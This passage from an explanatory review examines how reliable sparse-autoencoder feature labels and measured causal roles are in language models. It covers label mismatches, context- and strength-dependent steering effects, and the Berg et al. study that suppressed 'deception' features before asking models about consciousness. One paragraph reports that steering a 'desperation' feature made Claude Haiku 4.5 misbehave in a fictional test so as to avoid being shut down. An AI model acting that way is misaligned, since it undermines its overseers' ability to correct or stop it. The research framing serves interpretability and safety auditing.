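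*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an AI agent that tries to connect the contexts that activate a feature with the output patterns the feature promotes. In the middle layers, neither the activating texts nor a projection of the feature onto the vocabulary reliably showed what the feature did to the output. Rewriting those features' labels from the same activating texts is therefore unlikely to help.

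### Features that share a label

Two features can have the same label even though they do different things. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 labels that mention coffee across Llama's 32 layers, and three of them were exactly "references to coffee". With the favourite-drink prompt and a coefficient of 5, the feature in layer 6 produced little except "coffee" repeated many times, the one in layer 19 produced a fluent paragraph about coffee, and with the one in layer 29 the output still named a margarita.

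The same coefficient may not be comparable across layers, so this comparison may exaggerate some of the differences. But the layer 29 feature also has a different trigger, "coff", so the shared label is wrong for at least one of the three features. The label could still be right for both of the others, even if they affect the model differently.

More detailed labels don't always separate features either. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee features from layer 18 and wrote ten words or phrases to match each label, such as "Barista" and "Corner café" for café culture. If the labels captured the differences between the features, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list, but only two were. The measured differences in the features' responses are still valid, but the labels mostly fail to describe them. To write better labels, a labeller would have to compare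 the five features directly.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give a clearer example in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". Two of the features active on the question, A and B, looked almost the same. Both were active on text about the colour green, mainly in computer code, and both promoted words for green. Inhibiting A did not change the answer, but inhibiting B changed it to "Red".

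To find out why, Goel and colleagues looked at which later features A and B influence. A feature's effect on a later one depends on how well its decoder direction (the one it adds to the activations) matches the later feature's encoder direction (the one it reads from them). The invented "medical advice" feature has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). If a later feature has the encoder direction (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6, so each unit of activation raises the later feature's input by 0.6. A large dot product matters little if the two features are rarely active together, so the researchers also account for how often that happens.

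Feature A influenced features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. Feature B influenced features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". These influences suggested a new test, in which the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and lowered A. The answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

"Green" is true of both features, and both have a real causal role. The mistake is inferring that a feature with this label must be responsible for the answer about grass. "Green in hex codes" and "naming the colour green" would be better labels. The hex question gives the first some independent support, because the researchers predicted the result before trying it. To show that the features divide cleanly, we would also need to know that lowering B leaves the hex code unchanged.

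In a similar test, the researchers asked the model for the colour of a sapphire and inhibited each of three features that seemed to concern blue. One concerned colours in general, one concerned red, green and blue as a set, and one concerned naming the colour blue. Only inhibiting the last one changed the answer.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether information about later features helps in other cases. They collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike, where inhibiting only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The researchers scored each ranking by the position of the correct feature:

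normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means the correct feature came first, 1 means it came last, and random ordering averages 0.5. The last column below converts the scores into positions in a group of five.

| Information given about each feature | Normalised rank | Average position out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Activating examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
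| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

Opus did little better than chance when it had only the activating examples, which most labels are based on. Information about later features helped more than the list of promoted tokens, but even with all the information, Opus typically ranked the correct feature some way from the top. The researchers had chosen each group because its features looked alike, so we can't infer from the score with activating examples alone how well such examples would work for ordinary features. Ten groups is also a small sample, although Opus ranked each one several times. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

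A misleading label can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues found several features related to "desperation" and steered them while Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a fictional scenario in which it could misbehave to avoid being shut down. The model generally recognised the test and refused to misbehave. Raising one of the features made it misbehave, but raising the others didn't. According to the researchers, the effective feature influenced later features for acting on desperation, while the others influenced features for discussing it.

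The one feature in this scenario still has a real effect, but an auditor can't tell from the label "desperation" which feature to watch or whether the model feels anything. Labels that separated "acting out of desperation" from "talking about desperation" would be more useful, but they depend on how the researchers interpret the later features, and they could also be wrong. For now, the steering result is better evidence than the new labels.

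### How common are these mistakes?

We can't use most of these examples to estimate how often labels are wrong, because researchers picked them by hand. If somebody searched a thousand labels and published the ten worst, we would see the same ten whether the other 990 were good or bad. A single example like "coffin" refutes the claim that every label is reliable and shows what kind of test would catch the mistake, but it doesn't show that most labels are wrong.

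Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't representative. They argue that a method for safety-critical uses shouldn't have failures that are so easy to find. That is a fair demand, but it isn't an estimate of how often the method fails. They also found several features that worked well, including one labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". When they raised its activation and asked the model to describe the best thing that had ever happened to it, the model wrote about losing its sight. Successes like this one and the earlier Golden Gate Bridge feature are no better as evidence of how accurate the average label is.

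Anthropic's researchers chose their 29 features from an autoencoder with millions of them, selecting for a connection with bias and politics. *SAEExplainer* uses its two examples to show where its own labels improve on others. Han and colleagues' 14% is a proper count, but it covers only the first 100 features in one layer of an image network, and it measures a mismatch of location, not the share of labels that are wrong.

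To estimate how often labels fail, researchers have to draw features at random, decide in advance what would count as a failure, and test both what each feature responds to and what effects it has. Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew their features at random, so their average scores come closer to such an estimate, but a low average doesn't show which kind of mistake is responsible. The choice of prompts would also matter, since *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that steering the same feature can have different effects on different prompts.

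## Does a feature have one causal role?

In the examples so far, a feature's measured causal role was usually more trustworthy than its label. But researchers tend to measure a role on a few prompts, using one kind of intervention at one or two strengths, and then describe it as if it held everywhere. Several studies have varied these conditions and often found different effects.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

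Ablating a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activations, in an amount that depends on how active the feature is. In the invented network, no layers come between the activations and the scores, so removing the "medical advice" feature always changes the scores in the same proportions. In a real network, later layers combine the altered activations with information from the rest of the text, so the same subtraction can change different scores in different texts.

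In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active, removed the feature in each one, and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. Both runs used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, one with the feature and one without, so reconstruction error couldn't account for any difference.

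Each change is a long list of numbers, one per token, and so has a direction. The researchers scaled every change to a length of 1, which discards its size, and then averaged the similarity of all the pairs. For three changes v₁, v₂ and v₃, the mean pairwise similarity is

C = (v₁·v₂ + v₁·v₃ + v₂·v₃) / 3

If the three changes are identical, every product is 1 and C is 1. Suppose instead that the only tokens are "mg" and "grams", and that removing a feature in three contexts gives the changes (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Removal raises the score for "mg" in the first context, raises both scores in the second and lowers the score for "mg" in the third. The products are 0.6, −1 and −0.6, which add up to −1, so C is −1/3. The feature suppresses "mg" in the first two contexts and promotes it in the third, so neither description is correct on its own.

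Hoang and colleagues count a feature as having one fixed direction of effect if its C is at least 0.8. This standard allows some variation, since two changes with a similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart. A feature with a C of 0.75 fails even though its effects are still fairly alike, so they also looked for looser patterns, such as changes that vary but stay within a few directions.

### Features for copying and features for facts

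They studied two groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, using three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each. The first group came from four tasks in which the prompt at least partly determines the answer. In the copying task, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. The other tasks were matching trigger words to a label, completing rules about made-up words, and translating words in a format set by examples. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar standard within most families of prompts.

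The second group of features was involved in recalling which country a city is in, a fact the model had learned in training. An automatic search picked out features that could be swapped to make the model place Paris in Japan, ideally without changing its answers about the city's language or continent.

| Task and autoencoder | Features classified or tried | One fixed direction | A few directions | Widely scattered | No pattern identified |
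|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, rules and translation, all three | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Facts, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

The names in the last three rows refer to different ways of keeping the autoencoder sparse. The total of 239 includes a feature once for each task that selected it. The fact rows leave out thousands of features that had too few usable contexts. A few fact features fit other patterns, such as two opposite directions.

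A fixed direction is rare in both groups, at about 1% or less. The looser pattern describes between 14% and 36% of the fact features but only 1% of the others. Hoang and colleagues suggest that even a feature for France might not have one fixed effect. Depending on how a prompt is phrased, removing the feature might make another country or language more likely, or just change the grammar.

The scattered features still affect the model's accuracy. In the trigger-word task, a prompt might establish that "smell" and "produce" together mean "find", and then give a list of words that includes both. The TopK autoencoder had nine features for this task. Removing all nine at the last position of the prompt cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 such sets. None of the nine task features had one fixed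 direction of effect. One had effects within a few directions, three had scattered effects and five had no identifiable pattern.

The drop ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points across tasks and autoencoders, but it was always larger than the average drop for the comparison sets. These tests establish a role for each set of features, but they don't show whether every feature in a set is needed or what any one of them contributes.

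### When the effect changes but the rule doesn't

Scattered effects make sense for a feature that helps with copying. Removing the feature should lower the score for "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and for "car" when it is "car". The feature does the same job both times, but which score it affects depends on the word being copied.

Suppose the invented network has a feature of this kind. Removing it lowers the score for "mg" after a text that has been using milligrams, and the score for "grams" after a text that has been using grams. Written as changes to the two scores, these effects are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of 0. But one rule covers both: the feature promotes whichever unit the text used last. Its role is real, but we can describe it only as a function that takes a context and gives an effect.

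Semirealists already believe in properties like this. The share of light that a sheet of glass reflects depends on the angle at which the light hits it. For light polarized in the plane that contains the beams, Fresnel's tangent equation gives just under 1% at 45 degrees, zero at about 56 degrees and 24% at 80 degrees. A single equation gives all these results, so nobody concludes that glass has a separate disposition for every angle.

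For most features, however, nobody has the equation. A low C is consistent with a feature that follows a rule and with one whose effects follow no rule. To tell them apart, we have to state the rule and predict the effect in a new context. The invented feature should lower the score for "litres" after a text that has been using litres, and if it doesn't, the rule is wrong. Hoang and colleagues didn't test such predictions feature by feature, so "copying" is only a plausible account of what these features do. A rule like "the unit the text used last" also contains concepts, so describing roles as functions may not let us avoid them.

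Results from the TopK autoencoder give some indirect support for a general rule. Five of its features were selected on the copying task and nine on the trigger-word task, and four features were in both sets. A feature that is active in both tasks, whatever the words, is more likely to be tied to an operation than to a particular word. But it could be responding to something the prompts have in common, such as their format.

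The results come from one layer of one small model, on highly structured prompts. Two-thirds of the features in the first group had no identifiable pattern, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to those features. They also measured effects only on the final scores. A feature could have a consistent effect on the next layer that later layers then spread over many tokens. Its role would then be simple close to where it acts and complicated at the output.

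### The same feature at different strengths

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength of steering instead of the context. They tested small versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using a grid of steering strengths and different sets of directions. They scaled each feature's direction to length 1, multiplied it by a coefficient and added the result to the activations at every token. Qwen's activations have an average length of about 1,577 on the test prompts, so a coefficient of 500 adds a vector about a third as long.

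One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", for passages in which the model says it has no personal thoughts or feelings. The researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
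| Answers with varied, unrepeated wording | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the coefficient was raised or lowered, although we would expect from the label that raising it would make them more common or keep them common. At 500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation and pondering the nature of thought. Two language models labelled the feature from texts produced at this strength, without knowing where the texts came from. Both described a contemplative style applied to any topic, and neither mentioned disclaimers.

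The second row of the table weakens this result. Only 12 of the 96 answers at 500 were free of heavy repetition, and most of the others repeated the same few phrases. The contemplative voice is real, but in Qwen it mostly appears in text that is already breaking down.

A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, all 36 answers used a collective "we", compared with 6% without steering, and the wording was about as varied as normal. A disclaimer still appeared in 61% of the answers, so in most of them the new voice accompanied the disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing it.

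The researchers added the direction at every position, including those where the feature would normally be inactive, so the "we" is weak evidence of what the feature does without intervention. A semirealist can accept both voices as detected effects if the description includes the strength.

We can't tell from these examples how common such changes are. To find out, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features using 12,000 generated texts. Under a rule fixed in advance, a feature counted if steering it at some strength made its typical words much rarer while the text stayed coherent. One feature met the rule, and on inspection its steered texts were strings of words separated by commas.

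This null result doesn't show that features usually keep one role at all strengths. By the time steering was strong enough to change Qwen's style, the text had usually lost more than half its variety of wording, so there was little coherent text left in which to detect a change. The rule also couldn't have caught the disclaimer feature, because the words it tracked for that feature became more common at strength 500. The researchers therefore don't estimate how often a second voice occurs. They haven't run the screen on Gemma or Llama, whose text stays coherent at the strengths that change it.

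The study also found that standard coherence checks can miss breakdowns in steered text. These checks look for very short outputs and for a word or character repeated many times in a row. They detected no breakdown in some sets of texts with only a third of the normal variety of wording, because the model was repeating whole phrases. Unless researchers also check for repeated phrases, they may mistake some of the model's failure at high steering strength for the feature's effect.

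### Features that matter together

Removing a feature may have little effect because other features can play the same role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder and the cosmos. When they subtracted any one of them at a coefficient of 500, the model could still do ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe. When they subtracted all three at once, the model wrote, for example, a tomato soup recipe that had a title and a difficulty level but had invented codes in place of the content. A strict automatic check found such codes in 7 of 72 texts.

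Subtracting three directions changes the activations more than subtracting one, so the amount of change could have caused the codes. To test this, the researchers used 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the activations about as much as the three features had. The check flagged only 6 of 2,400 texts as containing codes, and most of those codes were ordinary abbreviations or repeated phrases. The researchers also tried five other sets of three features, matched for total strength. None of the 360 resulting texts contained the codes, although some of these sets did more damage of other kinds, such as endless repetition.

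So the kind of damage depends on which directions are involved, as well as how far the activations move. It's less certain that the features have to act together. When the philosophy feature alone was strong enough to cause the same distortion, codes appeared in 1 of 90 texts, and the margins of error for 1 in 90 and 7 in 72 overlap slightly. In Llama, subtracting three features made 21% of the answers to ordinary tasks break down, compared with none for a single feature at the same coefficient. But subtracting the single feature more strongly, to match the overall change, made 12.5% break down, so much of the difference may have come from strength. Random directions of the same size caused no breakdowns.

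If removing a feature changes nothing, the feature may still have been doing something, because every other feature was still there and could have made up for the loss. Similarly, a load hanging from several ropes may stay up when one is cut, even if that rope was carrying some of the weight.

### When ablation and steering disagree

Ablating an inactive feature subtracts zero, so it has no effect, however powerful the feature's direction might be. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found features for which the two standard interventions give opposite results for this reason.

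Bal used a toy network that compresses 32 input quantities into activations with eight entries. The network represents 22 of the quantities well, and because it is small, the direction for each of them is known exactly. Bal trained a good autoencoder and a deliberately poor one on the activations, then looked in each for features whose directions had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the known ones. The good autoencoder had a match for all 22 quantities, but two of the matching features were never active when their quantity was present. The poor one had matches for 18, and three of those features were never active when their quantity was present.

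The cause was the same in all five cases. The network had saved space by storing two quantities in exactly opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for both. Suppose the invented network stores weights along (0.6, 0.8) and volumes along (−0.6, −0.8), and a feature has w = d = (0.6, 0.8) with no threshold. On a text about a weight, w·h is 1 and the feature is active. On a text about a volume, w·h is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so ablating the feature does nothing. But if we steer by subtracting d, h goes from (−0.6, −0.8) to (−1.2, −1.6), which doubles the signal for volume.

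Bal found this pattern in all five pairs. Ablating the feature had no effect on the second quantity, while steering in the right direction changed that quantity between 143 and 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. The feature therefore appears to have either no role for that quantity or a very specific one, depending on the experiment. An engineer could use the direction to control the quantity, but couldn't use the feature's activity to monitor it.

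An earlier run gave a more striking figure for the poor autoencoder: 17 inactive features out of 22. That count includes every feature that was the closest available match, however bad, so it is weak evidence about features that pass the usual standard. Bal also tried 83 concepts on GPT-2 small. Only seven had a match, even at a lower standard, and one of those was inactive. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate for real models, and the toy results come from a single training run of each autoencoder. The explanation in terms of opposite directions doesn't depend on the rate, because it follows from the arithmetic of ReLU.

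A feature can also be active at exactly the right times and yet have no visible effect when its value is changed. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small networks on artificial languages, including one made of arithmetic expressions. They found a feature active only when a sequence was exactly one expression short of complete. They fixed its value at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum, expecting the network to stop too early or too late. In all four examples they give, the network still added the correct number of expressions.

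They got the same result with a feature for adjectives in a simplified form of English. Changing it had almost no effect on how many adjectives the network produced. These are old, tiny networks, and other features may have carried the same information. Still, judged only by what they responded to, both features would have seemed to have an important role.

### Layers and autoencoders

A feature that is active on only one word might have the simplest possible causal role. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied such features in several models, including versions of Gemma and Llama. They removed each feature where it was active and measured the change in the score for its own word, then compared this with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. Removing the single-word features lowered the score significantly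 more in 178 of the 208 layers tested.

This is good evidence for a fairly general effect, but "necessary" is a strong word for it. For features that respond to content nouns, the largest category, the average drop of 0.063 points cuts the odds of the word by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average drop of 0.52 points cuts the odds by about 40%.

The effect also depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. But removing an early feature caused several times more disturbance in the layers that followed. Which features seem to have the larger role therefore depends on whether we measure the final score or changes inside the network.

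Cho and colleagues also found differences between autoencoders from different research groups. After removing a feature, they ranked words directly from that layer's activations and checked whether the feature's word stayed near its old rank. It did for 96% to 98% of features in the LlamaScope autoencoders, which suggests that other features carry the same information. In the GemmaScope autoencoders for Gemma 2, it did for 62% to 71%.

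The difference may partly reflect the models, since these LlamaScope results come from Llama-based models and the GemmaScope results come from Gemma. Comparisons within one model are more informative, but their results are mixed. In Gemma 3 1B, the word kept its place for 91% of GemmaScope features but only 68% of features from BatchTopK, another type of autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were close, at 71% and 68%.

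A given direction has the same effect whichever autoencoder found it. But two autoencoders can each have a feature for "coffee" with different directions and different levels of activity, so ablating them subtracts different things. A role measured for one of these features therefore can't be attributed to "the coffee feature" in general, and Cho and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their ablations whenever they switch autoencoders.

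### Comparison with random directions

If a random direction passed the same tests as a learned feature, we would learn little from those tests about what training had found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values while the rest was trained.

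When the network ran on the reconstructed activations, the partly random autoencoders disturbed its predictions only modestly more than the trained ones did. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points did about as well as the trained ones, and sometimes better. In a test of how well a property of the input can be predicted from five features, the frozen versions scored only 3% to 8% lower than the trained ones. Hoang and colleagues report that the frozen versions were also comparable at causal editing, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening on features.

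This doesn't cast doubt on any measured effect, since even an arbitrary direction can have a causal role, like the horizontal arrow in the invented network. But a partly random autoencoder can also produce successful edits. To conclude from an edit that training has discovered one of the network's own units, we need evidence that the learned directions work better than partly random ones.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's comparison provides a little evidence that learned features have specific effects, because they damaged the output in ways that random directions of the same strength didn't. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which is about how well a whole dictionary performs on standard tests rather than the effects of pushing hard along a few chosen directions. Random directions also did some damage in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study, reducing the variety of Qwen's wording by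 about a third.

### Stating a role claim

A claim about a feature's role should therefore include the conditions of the measurement. "This feature produces AI disclaimers" includes none. A usable version would be "In layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, on eight questions about the model's identity, adding this direction with a coefficient of 500 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, mostly in repetitive text."

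Three of these conditions need stating every time, because changing any of them can change the effect:

- **Context.** Which texts did the researchers use, how did they choose them, and at which positions did they intervene?
- **Strength.** How much did they add or remove, compared with the feature's normal activity and the length of the activations?
- **Method.** Did they ablate, steer or fix the feature at a value, alone or with others, and what did they measure afterwards?

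The claim also has to specify the network, the layer and the direction itself, because the same label or feature number may refer to a different direction in another autoencoder.

Even with so many conditions, a semirealist's claim about a feature can extend beyond the cases tested. If researchers draw 60 prescriptions at random from a large collection and removing a feature lowers the score for "mg" in 58 of them, we can expect the same in most of the other prescriptions. If the effect grows steadily at coefficients of 100, 200 and 300, we can be fairly confident about the effect at 250. We have much less reason to extend the claim to recipes, to a coefficient of 1,000 or from ablation to steering, because changes of these kinds altered the effects in these experiments.

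Whether a feature has one causal role depends on how many of its effects a single rule can describe. A few features push the output in nearly the same direction in every context tested, so a short description is enough for them. Others may follow a rule that nobody has yet written down and tested. Until somebody does, a semirealist can believe that each measured effect is real and extends to similar cases, without assuming that all the effects belong to one role.

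## When may a conclusion rest on a label?

We can predict what subtracting a direction will do without naming the direction, but some conclusions depend on the name, such as conclusions about whether language models mean it when they deny being conscious. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) suppressed features labelled as deception and role-play, and the model said far more often that it was conscious. If those labels are right, the model's usual denials may be insincere.

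### Steering reports of consciousness

Berg and colleagues began with a prompt that gets models to describe experiences. They told each model to focus on its own focus, feed its output back into its input and avoid abstract, third-person explanations, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. They ran this 50 times on each of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Five models reported an experience every time, and the lowest rate was 66%. After control prompts, such as writing a history of Rome or generating ideas about consciousness, six of the models almost never reported one. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which reported an experience in 82% of runs after the Rome prompt and in 100% when it received only the final question.

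To test whether such reports are role-play, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and an autoencoder available through the company Goodfire. They chose features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly. They steered one feature at a time at settings from −0.6 to 0.6, with ten runs at each setting. For all six features they plotted, the model answered "yes" in nearly every run at negative settings and in far fewer runs at positive ones.

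They also steered two to four of the features together. The model affirmed that it was conscious in 96% of 50 runs with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 runs with them amplified, a gap much too large to be due to chance. It never reported an experience after the three control prompts, whichever way they steered.

Berg and colleagues also ran a test outside the subject of consciousness, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Truthfulness was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. They take this as a sign that the features affect honesty in general.

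### From the role to sincerity

The role claim is that, in Llama 3.3 70B after a self-referential prompt, subtracting these directions produces many more reports of consciousness than adding them. The evidence for this is good, but it would be better with a comparison like the one in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which also steered randomly chosen groups of features of the same size to check whether the deception features stood out. Without one, we can't tell how unusual the six features are. If each feature's effect were equally likely to go either way, all six would agree about one time in 32, but features with such similar labels may have similar directions, so we can't count them as six separate tests.

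Berg and colleagues' argument about sincerity depends on the label claim, which is that the model uses these directions to deceive or to play a role. AE Studio's *self referential ai*, a summary from the researchers' own company, explains that amplifying deception should increase the reports if they are simple role-play, but it decreased them. The paper adds that, taken at face value, this implies that the denials may be the role-play.

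The researchers don't claim that the models are conscious, and they allow that the reports may be a sophisticated simulation. They are right to be cautious, because even sincere reports wouldn't establish that the models are conscious, just as a person can sincerely report a memory of something that never happened.

### Criticism and replies

A critique on the technology site Habr objects to both halves of the study. The self-referential prompt forbids third-person explanations, so the model has little to use except the language of first-person experience. The critic gave Gemini 3.0 Pro a prompt with the same structure about running, and the model described burning calves and sweat in its eyes. This is a fair demonstration that such prompts can produce vivid reports of experiences that didn't take place.

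The same critic suggests that the "deception" features keep the model in its trained identity as an assistant, so that suppressing them removes a scripted denial. That would explain the steering results, but the critic doesn't test this new label, and the original label is untested too.

Berg and colleagues anticipated this objection and offer three replies. One is that suppression produced no reports after the control prompts, although if suppression removes a script, it should do so there too. This counts against the idea that the script alone held the reports back, but not against the idea that the reports depend on both the prompt supplying the language of experience and suppression weakening the denial.

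They also steered the features on requests for violent, sexual and other content that models learn to refuse, and found little systematic change. Average scores stayed close to the bottom of a five-point scale in most categories, although the average for toxicity was 1.00 under suppression and 2.05 under amplification. So suppression doesn't cancel a model's safety training in general, but it could still weaken a separate tendency to deny consciousness.

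Finally, they reply that if the training text merely associated self-reference with consciousness, the prompt about ideas of consciousness should have produced reports, and it didn't. But in discussing Claude 4 Opus, they suggest that raising the subject of consciousness directly triggers the trained disclaimer. That disclaimer could explain the missing reports here. They concede that they can't rule out some interference with what the model learned in training.

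Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, discusses a possibility that Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. Models may produce the language of experience by drawing on human self-descriptions in their training text, without representing this internally as a performance. Deception features would then be unrelated to the affirmations, and suppressing those features wouldn't make the affirmations more trustworthy. This explains how the affirmations could survive suppression, but their increase needs another explanation, such as a weakened habit of denial.

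Šekrst also traced where the denials come from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, an older collection of training text, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer one. It occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in a set of example dialogues used to turn a model into an assistant. The models in the study have at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama's 70 billion, but the counts show how heavily developers can train a denial. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations, because neither has been shown to depend on the state it describes.

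In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured denials in 115 models and argues that training a model to follow a set story about itself damages the credibility of all its self-reports. If so, nobody should cite a standard denial as evidence that a model has no experiences, and Berg and colleagues can accept that. But the unreliability of denials doesn't make a model's claims to have experiences trustworthy. To infer that, we would have to rely on the word "deception".

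### McDermott's renaming test

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described this kind of dependence on a name in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same title recommending the paper, says McDermott ridiculed mistakes he admitted making himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer would like part of a program to do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

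The programs of the time often stored knowledge as links between named items, such as a link from "happiness" to "state of mind". *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, explains that the "happiness" item contained nothing except its name, so if codes replaced the names, nobody could tell whether the link was about happiness or hamburgers.

Unlike that item, an autoencoder feature has measured responses and effects. Someone with only the measurements for the Arabic script feature could work out a suitable name for it. The renaming test is therefore not an objection to labels in general. It removes whatever the name merely suggested, and a name with enough evidence behind it can be recovered from that evidence.

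Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to measure. So in the table below, the six features become F1 to F6 and TruthfulQA becomes B1.

| Step in the argument | The step with codes | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppressing deception features gives more reports of consciousness than amplifying them | Lowering F1–F6 gives more reports than raising them | Yes, the researchers measured this |
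| 2. If the reports were role-play, amplifying deception and role-play would increase them | If the reports were role-play, raising F1–F6 would increase them | No, we have no reason to expect this |
| 3. Amplification reduced the reports, so they aren't role-play | Raising F1–F6 reduced the reports, so they aren't role-play | No, it depends on step 2 |
| 4. Suppressing deception makes answers more truthful than amplifying it | Lowering F1–F6 gives a higher score on B1 than raising them | Yes, the researchers measured this |
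| 5. The features therefore track honesty | F1–F6 therefore affect both the reports and the B1 score | Only the version with codes |
| 6. The denials may therefore be the role-play | The answers given when F1–F6 are raised may therefore be role-play | No, it depends on steps 2 and 5 |

We can still conclude that the model's affirmations of consciousness don't depend on F1–F6 being active, because it can make them while those features are strongly suppressed. If we had good evidence that Llama uses these features whenever it plays a role, step 2 would hold and so would step 3. The argument is reasonable in form but lacks that premise, which the labels seem to supply.

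Step 5 deserves more credit than the rest because its truthfulness test is an attempt to supply that premise. Nobody used TruthfulQA scores to write the labels, so the result could have contradicted them. But a language model scored the answers and was told to mark each one as either truthful or deceptive, so an honest mistake would count as deception. The paper also gives scores only for suppression and amplification, not for the unsteered model. If the unsteered model also gets 44%, suppression didn't make it more truthful, and amplification made its answers worse. Strong steering can damage answers in many ways unrelated to lying.

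Setting the names aside also makes it easier to consider a rival label, which is that some of the features may promote talk about pretence and hidden workings. Under amplification, some answers describe the model as simulating responses, fabricating awareness or maintaining an illusion. One reads "I am denying awareness because I was trained to do so", which would be an odd thing to say if the model had just become more deceptive. A model steered towards the subject of pretence and asked about itself might well say that it only appears to be conscious. This guess fits the reports at least as well as "deception" does, though it doesn't obviously explain why truthfulness fell in nearly every category of question. The "desperation" features showed that discussing something and acting on it can depend on different directions.

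### Why the original examples can't confirm a label

The texts on which a feature is most active are a weak test of its label. The explainer usually wrote the label by summarising those same texts, so they will nearly always fit it.

Prescriptions fit the labels "medical advice" and "quantities with units" equally well, so we need a different text to choose between them. Suppose that a feature for medical advice would be active on advice to see a doctor 90% of the time, while a feature for quantities with units would be active on it 10% of the time. If we start with even odds and the feature we are labelling is inactive on this advice, the odds become nine to one in favour of "quantities with units".

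An argument about effects can also be circular. Someone might say that the reports of consciousness are sincere because the suppressed features are for deception, and that we know the features are for deception because suppressing them produced sincere reports. Berg and colleagues avoid this by testing truthfulness on other questions, but a reader impressed by how well the label and the reports seem to fit may still reason this way.

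### New texts of the same kind

A label should also apply to texts that the explainer never saw, so one way to test it is to write some and run them through the network. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using an autoencoder with about a million features of Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it, so a feature active on seven of the ten has a sensitivity of 0.7.

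Most of the features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Those 82 features look easy to interpret, but they miss at least half of the texts that resemble their own examples.

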